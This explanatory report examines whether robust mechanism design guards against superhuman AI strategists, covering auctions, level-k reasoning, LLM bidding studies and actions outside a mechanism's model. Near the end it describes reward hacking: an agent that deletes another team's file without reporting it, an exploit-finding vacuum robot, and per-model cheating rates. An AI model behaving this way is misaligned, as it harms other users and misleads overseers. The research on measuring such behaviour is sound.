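# Whether worst-case mechanism design protects against superhuman AI strategists

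## What a worst-case guarantee is

Mechanism design is the branch of economics and computer science that studies how to write the rules of auctions, markets, votes and similar procedures so that the rules lead self-interested participants with private information to the outcome the designer wants. Worst-case (or robust) mechanism design also requires the rules to perform acceptably in every case on a stated list, including the least favourable one. This requirement matters more when some participants are AI systems that may plan better than everyone else involved, because the designer can no longer count on predicting what they will do.

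### A second-price auction

Suppose a painting is worth 10 to Ada, 9 to Bo and 4 to Cy. Each submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. These rules are an example of a mechanism, which turns participants' messages (here, bids) into an outcome and payments. A participant's type is what it privately knows, here only the value it puts on the painting. Its beliefs are the probabilities it assigns to the others' types and behaviour. A strategy specifies a message for every type the participant might have, such as "bid my value" or "bid four fifths of my value". A dominant strategy does at least as well as any other permitted strategy, whatever the other participants do.

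If all three bid their values, Ada wins, pays 9 and gains 1. To see whether anyone could have done better with a different bid, we can take Bo, whose value is 9, as an example and compare an honest bid with bids of 11 and 7. Of the rival bids, only the highest affects Bo's result.

| Highest rival bid | Bo bids 9 | Bo bids 11 | Bo bids 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | wins, gains 4 | wins, gains 4 | wins, gains 4 |
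| 8 | wins, gains 1 | wins, gains 1 | loses the painting, gains 0 |
| 10 | gains 0 | wins, pays 10, is 1 worse off | gains 0 |
| 12 | gains 0 | gains 0 | gains 0 |

In a second-price auction, the winner pays the highest rival bid, p, so a bidder's own bid determines whether it wins but not the price it pays. If the bidder values the item at v, winning is profitable exactly when p is below v, which is also when a bid of v wins. Bidding more than v changes the result only when p lies between v and the higher bid, and then the bidder wins at a loss. Bidding less than v changes the result only when p lies between the lower bid and v, and then the bidder misses a profitable purchase. Ties don't matter, because the bidder gains nothing from winning when p = v, and a tie at any other bid leads to one of the results above. Bidding one's value is therefore a dominant strategy, and economists call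 a mechanism with this property strategy-proof.

The argument doesn't depend on what Bo believes about Ada or on how clever Ada is. Both would matter if the winner paid its own bid instead. Ada would then want to bid just above Bo, Bo would want to anticipate that, and whoever guessed better would make the larger profit.

William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves extended the second-price rule to many goods, in what is now called the VCG mechanism. It collects everyone's reported values, picks the allocation with the highest total, and charges each participant the loss that their presence causes the others. In the auction for the painting, Bo would get a painting he values at 9 if Ada were absent, so she pays 9. Now suppose a seller offers a portrait and a landscape. Dee values the pair at 12 and has no use for one alone, Eli wants only the portrait, which he values at 7, and Fay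 wants only the landscape, which she values at 8. Eli and Fay win because their values total 15, more than Dee's 12. Without Eli, Dee would win both paintings, and the others' total value would be 12. With him, it is only Fay's 8, so Eli pays the difference, 4. By the same calculation, Fay pays 12 − 7 = 5.

Eli's gain is 7 − 4 = 3, which is also the amount by which his presence raises the total, from 12 to 15. Under VCG, a participant's gain always equals the total value with it present, counting its own true value and the others' reports, minus the total the others could have had without it. The participant can't affect the second total. The mechanism already maximises the first if the participant reports its true values, so lying can lower that total but never raise it.

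### What classical design takes for granted

Much of the theory from the 1970s and 1980s required less than a dominant strategy but made stronger assumptions. It assumed that the designer knows the probability distribution from which the participants' values are drawn. It also assumed that this distribution is common knowledge, meaning that all the participants know it, know that the others know it, and so on. Finally, it assumed that the participants play an equilibrium, in which each participant's strategy is the best reply to the others' strategies.

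With these assumptions, a designer can create a sale in which the seller captures the whole value of the good. *Robustness in Mechanism Design and Contracting* (Carroll 2018) gives an example with two buyers. With probability one half, their values are independent draws from the range 0 to 1; otherwise, they share a single value. Each buyer knows its own value but not which case has occurred. The seller sells to the higher bidder at the full amount of its bid and also makes each buyer accept a side bet. The buyer pays the seller 1 if the two bids differ and receives 1 if they match. A buyer who bids its true value breaks even on the purchase and, on average, on the bet, so it is just willing to take part. A buyer who bids less has no chance of matching the other bid, so it is certain to lose the bet, and that loss exceeds anything it could save on the price.

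Nobody runs such an auction, because buyers' beliefs can differ from what the seller assumed. A buyer who puts the chance of a match at 40% instead of 50% expects to lose 0.2 on the bet and does not take part. Worse, a buyer who can find out in advance whether the values match will take part only when they do. The seller then pays out 2 in bets and collects at most 1 for the good. The design works only if no participant predicts better than the seller assumed.

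Brooks (2026), in *Informational Robustness in Mechanism Design*, quotes the economist Robert Wilson's 1987 complaint that game theory does well at analyzing trading rules that everyone actually knows, but badly when it assumes that one player's probability estimates about another are also common knowledge. Wilson expected progress to come from removing such assumptions one by one.

### Relaxing beliefs, then depth of reasoning

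Worst-case mechanism design first dealt with participants' beliefs. Bergemann and Morris (2005) wrote in *Robust Mechanism Design* that the literature "assumes too much common knowledge", and asked what a designer can achieve when participants may hold any beliefs about each other, and any beliefs about those beliefs. Giving each participant a dominant strategy is sufficient, since that strategy is best whatever the participant believes. Whether it is also necessary depends on the task. It is necessary in an auction that must give a good to the bidder who values it most, when each bidder knows its own value.

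Some mechanisms guarantee a better result across all possible beliefs than any dominant-strategy mechanism can. In an example that Carroll adapts from Bergemann and Morris, one participant picks a pair of outcomes and a second participant picks one outcome from the pair. The first participant's best choice depends on its guess about the second, but every guess leads to an outcome that the planner accepts. No dominant-strategy mechanism achieves this. For a seller who wants revenue, the comparison depends on the distribution of values. Kim-Sau Chung and Jeffrey Ely showed in 2007 that, under a regularity condition on that distribution, no auction guarantees more revenue across all possible beliefs than the best dominant-strategy auction. Brooks notes that without the condition, some auctions guarantee more.

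Equilibrium play is the other assumption to relax. People in experiments often fail to reason all the way to an equilibrium, and level-k models describe them by how many steps they take. A level-0 player does not reason about the others at all; Kneeland (2017), in *Mechanism design with level k types*, notes that theorists generally assume such a player acts at random. A level-1 player picks the best response to level 0, a level-2 player the best response to level 1, and in general

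$$a^{(k)} = BR\left(a^{(k-1)}\right),$$

where a⁽ᵏ⁾ is the action of a level-k player and BR stands for "best response to".

*Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) illustrates the steps of reasoning with a game. Two players each name a whole number from 50 to 70 and receive that amount. A player who names exactly 2 less than the other receives 24 extra, and one who names exactly 1 less receives 8 extra. A level-0 player ignores the other player and names 70. A level-1 player answers 70 with 68, a level-2 player answers 68 with 66, and so on down to 50 at level 10. Deeper reasoning helps only if it fits the opponent. Against someone who names 62, the best answer is 60, and a player who reasons further and names a lower number misses the 24 extra.

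Experiments of this kind usually test the depths that human subjects reach, which are at most about four. Zhang and Sarkar tested four language models, none of them the strongest of late 2026, at depths up to ten. When told the opponent's level, every model came within one step of the right depth in more than 80% of trials in each of four games. When the models had to infer the level from 30 of the opponent's past moves, they did far worse, and in one game they found the exact answer less than 3% of the time.

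In the second-price auction, this depth of reasoning makes no difference. Bidding one's value is a best response to level-0 bids, whatever they are, and it remains a best response at every higher level.

Theorists disagree about how much a designer could gain by exploiting shallow reasoning. *Level-k Mechanism Design* (de Clippel, Saran and Serrano, 2019) finds that a designer can bring about much the same set of outcomes under level-k reasoning as under equilibrium. But *Mechanism Design without Rational Expectations* (2023) cites a 2021 analysis by Vincent Crawford in which level-k reasoning makes some outcomes attainable that equilibrium play rules out. Even if Crawford is right, the extra outcomes are of doubtful use against AI participants, because rules that work only when people stop after one or two steps of reasoning are not guaranteed to work against a participant that takes ten.

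### The worst-case criterion

Once the designer gives up a single assumed distribution, expected performance is no longer available as a yardstick. Leonid Hurwicz, one of the founders of the field, suggested a substitute in 1972: judge a mechanism by its least favourable case. In symbols, the designer solves

$$\max_{M}\ \min_{c \in C}\ V(M, c),$$

where M runs over the mechanisms the designer could use, C is the set of cases under consideration, and V(M, c) is how well the designer does with mechanism M in case c. The inner minimum is the guarantee of M, the performance it reaches in every case in C. The outer maximum picks the mechanism with the best guarantee. (V itself can be a plain payoff, a share of what was attainable, or a shortfall from it with the sign reversed.)

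The guarantee depends on C, which the designer chooses. Suppose a seller names a price to a single buyer, who takes it or leaves it. If C holds every value from 4 to 10, a price of 4 guarantees 4, and any higher price guarantees nothing, because the buyer's value might be lower. If the seller is willing to rule out values below 9 for the same buyer, a price of 9 guarantees 9. If C extends down to 0, no price guarantees anything. A larger C gives a safer but usually smaller guarantee, and the seller cannot work out from the mathematics alone how large C should be.

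C does not have to be a list of values. Brooks distinguishes three things over which researchers take the minimum: what participants know and believe, the underlying preferences and other facts, and which equilibrium participants play. Other choices are possible. In 2002, Kfir Eliaz studied mechanisms that must deliver good outcomes even when up to a fixed number of participants behave completely unpredictably. Those participants still choose among the moves that the mechanism offers, so even this set of cases does not cover an AI that acts outside the mechanism. Carroll observes that researchers usually assume, without stating it, that participants interact only through the mechanism. Collusion before an auction and resale after it both break that assumption, and an action missing from the model is outside C however large C is.

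### What counts as a superhuman strategist

In this report, a superhuman AI strategist is a participant that plans, predicts others and searches for profitable actions better than any of the people who take part in the mechanism or run it. The same system might therefore qualify in a small online auction but not in a spectrum sale full of hired specialists. It need not be hostile or have any aim beyond a good result for its owner.

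In planning, the best models of late 2026 come close to perfect play where researchers can measure it. Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) found in *GENSTRAT* that, on 27 card games with known solutions, frontier models break even against an equilibrium opponent and 99.1% of GPT-6 Astra's decisions could not have been improved on. However, the models chose from a fixed menu of moves, so they could not look for actions outside the rules. In prediction, the best models are about level with the best humans. Alexander (2026) judges in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters equal or beat top humans on traditional questions, while Ben Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professionals finished ahead of the ten best bots by a statistically insignificant margin.

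There are four main views on whether worst-case rules protect a designer against a superhuman AI strategist. One is that cleverness gains nothing where a dominant strategy exists, because there is nothing left to work out. Another is that the danger lies in actions the model omits. A third is that worst-case design gives up too much in ordinary cases to protect against rare ones. The fourth is that simple, transparent formats are safer because they leave less to attack. The disagreement comes down to six questions: whether one participant can gain by posing as several, whether speed gives an advantage when the rules ignore time, whether participants can profit from deals outside the mechanism, whether they can exploit gaps and ambiguities in the rules, whether a one-round guarantee survives repeated play, and how far a proof about a mechanism applies to the system that runs it.

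## The view that a clever participant gains nothing against a dominant strategy

People who hold this view argue that extra strategic skill has no use within the rules of a strategy-proof mechanism, because one strategy is best whatever the other participants do. A participant can't improve on it by predicting rivals more accurately, reasoning further ahead, or finding a better reply to what it expects. Someone who learns the strategy from a textbook does as well as someone who works it out from a perfect model of everyone else. The designer therefore doesn't need to know how capable the participants are.

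### Making guesswork unnecessary

Economists were pursuing this aim by 1961, when Vickrey's *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* took up Abba Lerner's suggestion that a state agency could correct imperfect markets through "counterspeculation". Lerner hadn't made clear how. Vickrey found that the agency would need honest reports of supply and demand, and that paying traders enough to report honestly would probably cost more than the scheme was worth. For a single item, however, the second-price rule gets honest reports without a subsidy.

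Vickrey compared it with the usual practice, in which the winner pays its own bid. Suppose there are N bidders, and each one's value v is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. In equilibrium each bids

$$b = \frac{N-1}{N}\,v,$$

so with three bidders each offers two thirds of its value. The formula is right only if the values really do come from that range and the other bidders use the formula too. A bidder who doubts either has to study the rivals' likely values and habits. The second-price rule makes this study "entirely superfluous", in Vickrey's words, as long as the bidders don't collude. Each bidder can attend to what the item is worth in its own hands.

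This works only if the winner pays the second-highest bid. Vickrey showed that if the winner paid the third-highest bid, bidders would want to bid somewhat more than their values. How much more would depend on what the others were doing, which each bidder would again have to guess.

### Software agents as ideal participants

Critics of game theory have long complained that real people are less rational than its models require. In *Economic Mechanism Design for Computerized Agents*, Varian (1995) thought the complaint was fair but suggested that "hyper-rational" models might suit software agents, which have much more computing power than people.

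Varian also saw a danger that human bidders seldom face. A program that buys on someone's behalf has to know the most its owner would pay, and a seller who learned that figure could charge exactly that much. A selling program can give itself away even if nobody reads its memory. If it accepts any offer above its owner's minimum, a buyer can start at zero and raise the offer in small steps until the program accepts, and so buy at little more than the minimum. A dominant-strategy mechanism removes this need for secrecy. In a second-price auction the agent announces its owner's value anyway, and the announcement doesn't set the price it pays. (The argument covers a single sale. Varian noted that records of past behaviour also help a seller to estimate what a buyer would pay.)

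A designer also loses nothing by restricting what agents can communicate. Suppose a complicated mechanism with many kinds of messages gives every participant a dominant strategy. The designer can replace it with one that asks each participant for its type and then carries out the matching strategy on its behalf. The outcome is the same, and honest reporting is now the dominant strategy. Economists call this result the revelation principle. An agent capable of very elaborate negotiation can therefore do no better in the complicated mechanism than it would by stating its type in the simple one.

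Twenty years later, Parkes and Wellman (2015) made the case more generally in *Economic reasoning and artificial intelligence*. They described AI research as trying to build *machina economicus*, a synthetic version of the perfectly rational agent in economics textbooks. If it succeeds, they argued, economists' theories of how to design rules may apply better to AIs than to people. On this account, a dominant-strategy guarantee is more dependable with capable AI participants, because they are less likely than people to misunderstand what is in their interest.

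### Every belief and every depth of reasoning

The view also has a theorem behind it. Suppose a designer wants a particular rule f, which assigns an outcome (including payments) to every combination of types, and wants it to work whatever the participants believe about one another. One way to achieve this is to make f ex post incentive compatible. Write θ for the full list of types, θᵢ for participant i's own type, θ₋ᵢ for everyone else's, and uᵢ for i's payoff. The condition is

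$$u_i\big(f(\theta_i,\theta_{-i}),\theta\big)\;\ge\;u_i\big(f(\theta_i',\theta_{-i}),\theta\big)$$

for every participant i, every list θ and every false report θᵢ′. In words, if the others report truthfully, i would not regret having done the same even after learning all their types. Such a rule is clearly safe against any beliefs. If honesty is best for every list of types, it is also best on average, whatever probabilities a participant attaches to the lists.

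Bergemann and Morris proved the converse for problems where the designer wants a single outcome for each list of types, or can use payments without restriction. In these problems, a rule works under all beliefs only if it is ex post incentive compatible. The equivalence can fail elsewhere, for instance when the payments have to sum to zero.

When each participant knows its own value, the condition is the same as having a dominant strategy. The others' types then affect i only through their reports. Since every possible report is the honest report of some type, a strategy that is best against all honest reports is best against all reports, including foolish or malicious ones. A designer who sets out to guard only against unknown beliefs therefore also guards against unknown depth of reasoning.

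This does not imply that the seller earns more. Bergemann and Morris (2012), in *An Introduction into Robust Mechanism Design*, describe an analysis by Hanming Fang and Morris in which each bidder knows its own value and also sees a noisy signal of its rival's. The signal is useful to a bidder in a first-price auction but not in a second-price auction. The standard result that both formats bring in the same average revenue no longer holds, and neither format always brings in more.

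### How AI bidders play

A participant who has a dominant strategy may still fail to play it. Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, tested five language models in auctions. The September 2026 version of the paper includes a reasoning model, GPT-5-mini. Each auction had three bidders, all run by the same model. Each bidder received the rules, a value or a signal of that value, and an instruction to maximise its expected profit. It bid once, without feedback from earlier auctions.

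The researchers measured how far bids strayed from the theoretical benchmark, which in a second-price auction with known values is the bidder's own value. Their measure is the average size of the error as a percentage of the average benchmark bid:

$$\text{deviation} = 100\times\frac{\text{average of }|b-b^{*}|}{\text{average of }b^{*}},$$

where b is the actual bid and b* the benchmark. They estimated the human figures from statistics in published laboratory experiments.

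The experiment used two kinds of values in a sealed-bid second-price auction. Independent values were drawn at random from 0 to 49. Related values had one component common to all three bidders and another specific to each, so a bidder with a high value could expect its rivals to have high values too. Bidding one's value is a dominant strategy in both cases.

| Bidder | Deviation, independent values | Deviation, related values |
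|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.2% | 1.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.0% | 8.0% |
| GPT-4o | 8.7% | 10.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 9.7% | 9.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 54.9% | 53.1% |
| People (estimated) | 5.6% | 9.3% |

The reasoning model came close to the theory, while the smallest model missed by more than half. The three in between erred about as much as people do, though often in the opposite direction: people tend to bid above their values in this auction, and most of the models that strayed bid below. Since GPT-5-mini dates from August 2025 and stronger models have followed, failure to find the dominant strategy is unlikely to be a weakness of a superhuman strategist. (Some of the models did even better when the same auction took the form of a rising price clock.)

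When bidding one's true value is a dominant strategy, a stronger bidder can't exploit the errors of weaker ones. If a bidder values an item at 30 and bids 27, its rival may win more often or pay less. But the rival gets that benefit by bidding its own value, as it would have done anyway, and an honest bidder with no skill would get just as much. In first-price auctions with independent values, GPT-5-mini was again almost exactly at the equilibrium, and the other four models strayed by 24% to 38%. A participant who could predict those errors would profit by departing from the equilibrium bid. Shah and colleagues didn't measure such a profit, because they never put different models in the same auction.

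In a smaller study, truthful bidding depended heavily on the model. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, ran 30 sealed-bid auctions with each of two Llama models, using three bidders with values such as 40, 65 and 90. As the bidder with the highest value, Llama 4 Scout bid exactly 90 every time. Llama 3.1 8B bid its exact value once, and its bids ranged from 75 to 100. The item still went to the bidder who valued it most in all 60 auctions, since even a bid of 75 beats a rival who values the item at 65. They conclude that a mechanism's incentive guarantee doesn't automatically carry over to the models' behaviour. That is a concern for the owner of an agent that bids badly. It matters less to a designer who fears the cleverest participant, since the untruthful bids came from the weaker model and brought it no advantage.

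### Decisions without a dominant strategy

The argument so far assumes a dominant strategy exists, but many decisions have none. Suppose Ada, Bo and Cy jointly choose one project to fund, and each must give all their votes to a single project.

| Investor | Votes | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 4 | bridge | school | park |
| Bo | 3 | school | park | bridge |
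| Cy | 2 | park | school | bridge |

If everyone votes for their favourite, the bridge wins with 4 votes. Cy would do better to vote for the school, which would then beat the bridge by 5 votes to 4. But Bo could similarly vote for the park. If both of them switch, the park gets 3 votes, the school gets 2, and the bridge wins again. Cy's best vote depends on how Bo votes, so Cy has an advantage if Cy predicts Bo better than Bo predicts Cy.

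Changing the voting rule doesn't solve the problem. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that when at least three outcomes are possible and participants may rank them in any order, the only strategy-proof mechanisms are dictatorships, in which one participant's ranking alone decides the result. The theorem doesn't apply to auctions, where every bidder would rather pay less than more and no bidder cares what the others pay, so the designer can rule out most rankings in advance. It also doesn't apply to votes between two options. It does apply to elections with several candidates and to most committee decisions in which nobody pays for getting their way. Albayaydh and Zhao conclude that some mechanisms are strategy-proof, but fewer than the phrase "mechanism design solves incentives" suggests.

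### When a bidder's value depends on what others know

Even in a second-price auction, the proof that truthful bidding is a dominant strategy requires each bidder to know how much it values the item. Bidders for an oil field often don't, because the amount of oil is the same for whoever wins and each has only part of the evidence. Ex post incentive compatibility then no longer means that truthful reporting is a dominant strategy. *Ex post implementation in environments with private goods* (Bikhchandani, 2006) defines it as meaning that a buyer can do no better than report truthfully if the other buyer reports truthfully, which doesn't cover a buyer who expects the other to do something else.

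For example, suppose an oil field has a northern and a southern half. Ada has surveyed the north and knows it is worth x. Bo has surveyed the south and knows it is worth y. Each figure is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, and the whole field is worth x + y to either of them. In a second-price auction, bidding twice their own figure is an equilibrium. If x is 6, Ada bids 12 and wins whenever y is below 6. She then profits, because she pays 2y for something worth 6 + y. If y is above 6, she loses the auction, but winning would have cost her more than the field was worth. In both cases, she could not have done better with a different bid.

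If Bo reasons only one step, he treats Ada's bid as random noise, takes her half to be worth its average of 5, and bids y + 5. The field is worth 6 + y to Ada, so she makes a profit of 1 by winning at Bo's bid, whatever y is. She should therefore bid at least 15 to win every time, whereas her equilibrium bid of 12 loses whenever y is above 7. If x were 4, she would lose 1 every time she won, so she should stay out. Her best bid depends on how deeply Bo reasons. The auction therefore no longer protects against differences in depth of reasoning, as it did with private values, and a bidder can gain by modelling a rival well.

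Designers often can't have even this weaker property. In the oil example, each bidder's information is a single number. Bikhchandani gives the example of a buyer with two estimates, one of the part of the value that is the same for everyone and one of the part that is personal to the buyer. Other buyers care only about the first estimate, so no single number captures what matters to everyone. Jehiel, Meyer-Ter-Vehn and colleagues (2006), in *The Limits of Ex-Post Implementation*, proved that when information has several dimensions and affects other people's values, the only deterministic rules that satisfy ex post incentive compatibility, except in special cases, choose the same outcome whatever anyone reports. Any other rule would require certain rates at which one piece of information substitutes for another to be the same for all participants, and for almost all ways of valuing the outcomes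 these rates differ.

Bikhchandani showed that the result is less damaging for ordinary sales. The theorem assumes that at least two participants care about the choice between any two outcomes. This assumption fails when a seller offers a private good, because a buyer who doesn't get it is indifferent between the good going to a rival and the seller keeping it. Bikhchandani used this to construct an ex post incentive compatible auction that responds to the buyers' information. However, the seller sometimes keeps the good when the two highest values are close, even though a buyer values it more. Because the auction is ex post incentive compatible but not strategy-proof, its guarantee still depends on the other buyers reporting honestly.

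### The advantage of knowing more

Better information can benefit a bidder even when she simply bids what she thinks the item is worth. Suppose an oil field is equally likely to be worth 4 or 12, and its value is the same to Ada and Bo. If neither knows which, both bid the average, 8, in a second-price auction, and the winner pays 8 and on average gains nothing. Suppose instead that Ada has an AI system that can tell the field's value from the geological data, while Bo still bids 8. Ada bids the true value, so when the field is worth 12 she wins it, pays 8 and gains 4.

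| The field is worth | Ada bids | Bo bids | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 8 | Bo wins, pays 4, gains 0 |
| 12 | 12 | 8 | Ada wins, pays 8, gains 4 |

Ada now gains 2 on average, and the seller's average revenue falls from 8 to 6. She knows the field's value and bids it, which is her dominant strategy. She hasn't broken a rule, misled anyone or tried to predict Bo.

Bo gains nothing from any bid, because he wins only at a price equal to what the field is worth. If preparing a bid costs him anything, he does better to stay away, and then Ada gets the field for the seller's minimum price. The second-price rule at least protects him from a loss. If the winner paid their own bid and Ada foresaw that Bo would bid 6, she would bid slightly more than 6 when the field was worth 12 and let him win when it was worth 4. Bo would then win only when he was overpaying by 2. Economists call this the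 winner's curse, because winning is evidence that the winner bid too much.

Shah and colleagues also tested auctions of this type, in which the item was worth the same to every bidder but each saw only a noisy signal of its value. GPT-5-mini was no longer close to the benchmark, deviating by 15% under the second-price rule and 30% under the first-price rule. GPT-4o deviated by 41% and 60%, and people by an estimated 18% and 48%. These auctions leave a stronger bidder much more room to improve on today's play than second-price auctions with known values do.

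A defender of the view can reply that Ada's gain comes from information, not strategy. A company with a better geologist would have the same edge, and few people think auctions should prevent that. The field is also worth the same to both bidders, so no value is lost when the better-informed one wins. This reply is fair if the designer cares only about who gets the field, but it doesn't help a government that is selling the field to raise money. Information is also hard to separate from intelligence in an AI system, which may know more than its rivals only because it draws better conclusions from the same data.

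How well the view holds in practice depends on why people are bidding, as Vickrey partly acknowledged in 1961. He wrote that bidders avoid the most guesswork when they want an item for different purposes or will sell it in different areas. When they are wholesalers who will all resell in the same market, estimating what the item is worth to oneself is much the same as estimating what it is worth to everyone else. A trading program that buys to resell is in the wholesalers' position, unlike a household buying a sofa to sit on.

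## The view that the danger lies in actions the model omits

The proof that honest bidding is a dominant strategy compares an honest bid only with other bids. People who hold this view accept the proof but point out that a bidder can do many things besides bid. In the painting auction, where Ada, Bo and Cy value the painting at 10, 9 and 4, an honest bid gains Ada 1. But if she falsely tells Bo that the painting is a forgery, and he believes her and stays home, she pays Cy's 4 and gains 6. The proof doesn't cover this lie because it holds Bo's bid fixed while comparing Ada's options, and the lie changes Bo's bid.

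The lie is an example of an omitted channel, an action that a participant can take in the real world but that is missing from the model used to prove the guarantee.

### The argument step by step

Let S be the set of strategies in the model, such as all possible bids, and let A be everything the participant could actually do. S is a part of A. The guarantee is

$$u(\text{truth},r)\;\ge\;u(s,r)\quad\text{for every } s\in S \text{ and every } r,$$

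where r is what the other participants do within the mechanism and u is the participant's payoff. The inequality doesn't cover an action that is in A but not in S. That action might pay less than honesty or far more, and the proof gives no information either way.

To bring in ability, let F(k) be the part of A that a participant of ability k can find and carry out. Let U(a) be the payoff from action a after all its effects, including any effect on rivals' bids. The participant's advantage over an honest bidder is then

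$$G(k)=\max_{a\in F(k)}U(a)\;-\;U(\text{truth}).$$

If F(k) contains only strategies in S, the advantage is zero for every k, which is why a participant gains nothing by being cleverer inside a strategy-proof mechanism. If F(k) extends beyond S and grows with k, the advantage can't fall as k rises, and it increases whenever the participant discovers a more profitable strategy.

| Premise | Logical or empirical |
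|---|---|
| Honesty is best among the strategies in S | Logical, once someone has proved it |
| This implies nothing about the rest of A | Logical |
| Participants have actions outside S | Empirical, and almost always true |
| One of those actions pays more than honesty, after costs and penalties | Empirical, and different for each mechanism |
| More capable participants find more of them | Empirical |
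| Participants use what they find | Empirical; depends on owners, training and the law |

A designer can accept the argument's logic and still reject its conclusion. If the seller has an expert authenticate the painting in public, Ada's story no longer works, and the fourth premise fails for that action. The argument shows that the guarantee does not cover the rest of A, but how dangerous those actions are depends on the particular market.

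### The same argument about human bidders

In the 2000s, several economists made much the same case about auctions with human bidders. Rothkopf (2007) knew of no general VCG auction in real commerce and tried to explain why in *Thirteen Reasons Why the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Process Is Not Practical*. Some of the reasons don't involve omitted actions. For instance, a VCG bidder may have to value every combination of the items on sale, and 20 items make more than a million combinations. Rothkopf acknowledged that computerized bidding agents might overcome some of the thirteen problems.

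Better bidding software would do less about Rothkopf's other reasons. He observed that auction theory generally assumes that an auction has rules and that people will follow them. Four of the reasons are kinds of cheating: fake bids by the seller, conspiracies among bidders, conspiracies between buyers and sellers, and bids under false names. Another is that a strategy-proof auction may stop being strategy-proof when a similar one follows it.

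Rothkopf also described what outsiders can do with an honest bid. A construction firm whose true cost is $100 million wins a government contract under the second-price rule. The next-lowest bid is $150 million, so the firm receives that amount and expects a profit of $50 million. But the bids are public, and the banks, labour unions and licensing boards it still has to negotiate with now know that it has $50 million to spare. Suppose they extract a fifth of the gap between the two bids, or $10 million. If the firm had bid $140 million, the visible gap would have been $10 million and they would have extracted only $2 million. The firm might reasonably accept some risk of losing the contract to save the other $8 million. The model omits the outsiders' actions, but those actions change the firm's best bid, so honesty is no longer a dominant strategy even within S.

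Ausubel and Milgrom, in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction* (2006), showed how VCG can distort decisions that bidders make before the auction. In their example, a government sells two spectrum licences. One company will pay $2 billion for the pair and nothing for a single licence. Two others each value a single licence at $2 billion and want only one. These two win and together gain $4 billion, because each pays nothing when the other bidders get $2 billion of value from the licences whether or not it takes part.

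Now suppose these two companies could merge and make the pair of licences worth $4 billion plus X. The merged company would have to pay $2 billion to outbid the remaining rival, so it would gain $2 billion plus X. The companies will merge only if X is more than $2 billion, even though any positive X would make the licences more valuable. Ausubel and Milgrom concluded that VCG gives the right incentives for bidding "with a fixed set of bidders". The companies choose whether to merge before the auction, and the model doesn't include that choice.

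They also showed that a designer can sometimes prove that an action the model omits is harmless. If every bidder treats the items as substitutes, so that a higher price for one never reduces its demand for another, then under VCG a bidder can't profit by posing as several bidders, and losing bidders can't profit by colluding. The company that wants both licences or neither doesn't meet this condition. If it were willing to pay $1 billion for each licence separately, the two winners would pay $1 billion each.

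Klemperer (2002) argued in *What Really Matters in Auction Design* that most auction theory is of secondary importance to people who design auctions. The theory mostly assumes a fixed number of bidders who don't cooperate. Klemperer thought designers should worry about collusion and about companies that keep competitors out, as any industry regulator would.

Pacific Telephone, for example, wanted the Los Angeles mobile-phone licence that the US government auctioned in 1995. It already ran the local fixed-line network, so rivals had reason to fear the winner's curse: if they outbid it, they had probably overestimated what the licence was worth. Pacific Telephone hired a prominent auction theorist to explain this to the industry in seminars, and placed full-page advertisements in the cities where its main competitors had their headquarters. The licence sold for $26 per resident. The Chicago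 licence sold for $31 per resident, although people in the industry thought that market less valuable, and the local network operator there was ineligible to bid.

Glaxo had similar success when it bid £9 billion for the drug company Wellcome that same year and signaled that it would almost certainly top any rival offer. Zeneca was willing to pay about £10 billion if it could be sure of winning, and Roche considered £11 billion. Because a bid would have cost tens of millions of pounds to prepare, neither made one, and Glaxo bought Wellcome at its original price. Both sales used rising bids instead of VCG, but a sealed second-price auction would have the same weakness. Its guarantee applies only to bidders who take part, and a company that expects to lose has little reason to pay to prepare a bid.

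### Machines that search for loopholes

These cases needed people with an unusual idea and the resources to carry it out. In *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021), the security researcher Bruce Schneier argued that AI would make such ideas much easier to find. He defined a hack as something that a system allows but that its designers neither intended nor anticipated. On this definition, tax codes and financial markets can have hacks just as software does, and tax accountants already search the law for them. An AI could do the same search faster and across many more systems of rules.

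An AI system wouldn't need bad intentions to find an action its designers had left out of their model. Schneier described a programmer who wanted a robot vacuum cleaner to stop bumping into furniture and rewarded it for not triggering its bumper sensors. It learned to drive backwards, because there were no sensors on the back. Its search had included ways to avoid the sensors that the programmer hadn't pictured.

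Schneier expected financial markets to be among the first targets, because computers can already process their rules. Someone could give an AI the world's financial data, laws and news and tell it to make as much legal profit as possible. He thought vague rules would hold AI systems back for some time. That protection has since weakened, because language models now work from rules in ordinary prose, as they did in the auction experiments of Shah and colleagues.

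### How often AI agents leave the intended route

Researchers now measure how often AI agents engage in reward hacking, which means completing tasks in ways that the people who set them would reject. The security startup Gray Swan included a test for this in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety results launched in December 2026. The test has 25 scenarios based on ordinary work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that these cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. An agent counts as cheating if it tampers with the scoring, reaches the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

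For each model, Gray Swan calculates the share of runs in which the agent cheated and averages it over the 25 scenarios. It keeps the scenarios private so that developers can't train on them. The figures below come from the tracker and from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
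| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

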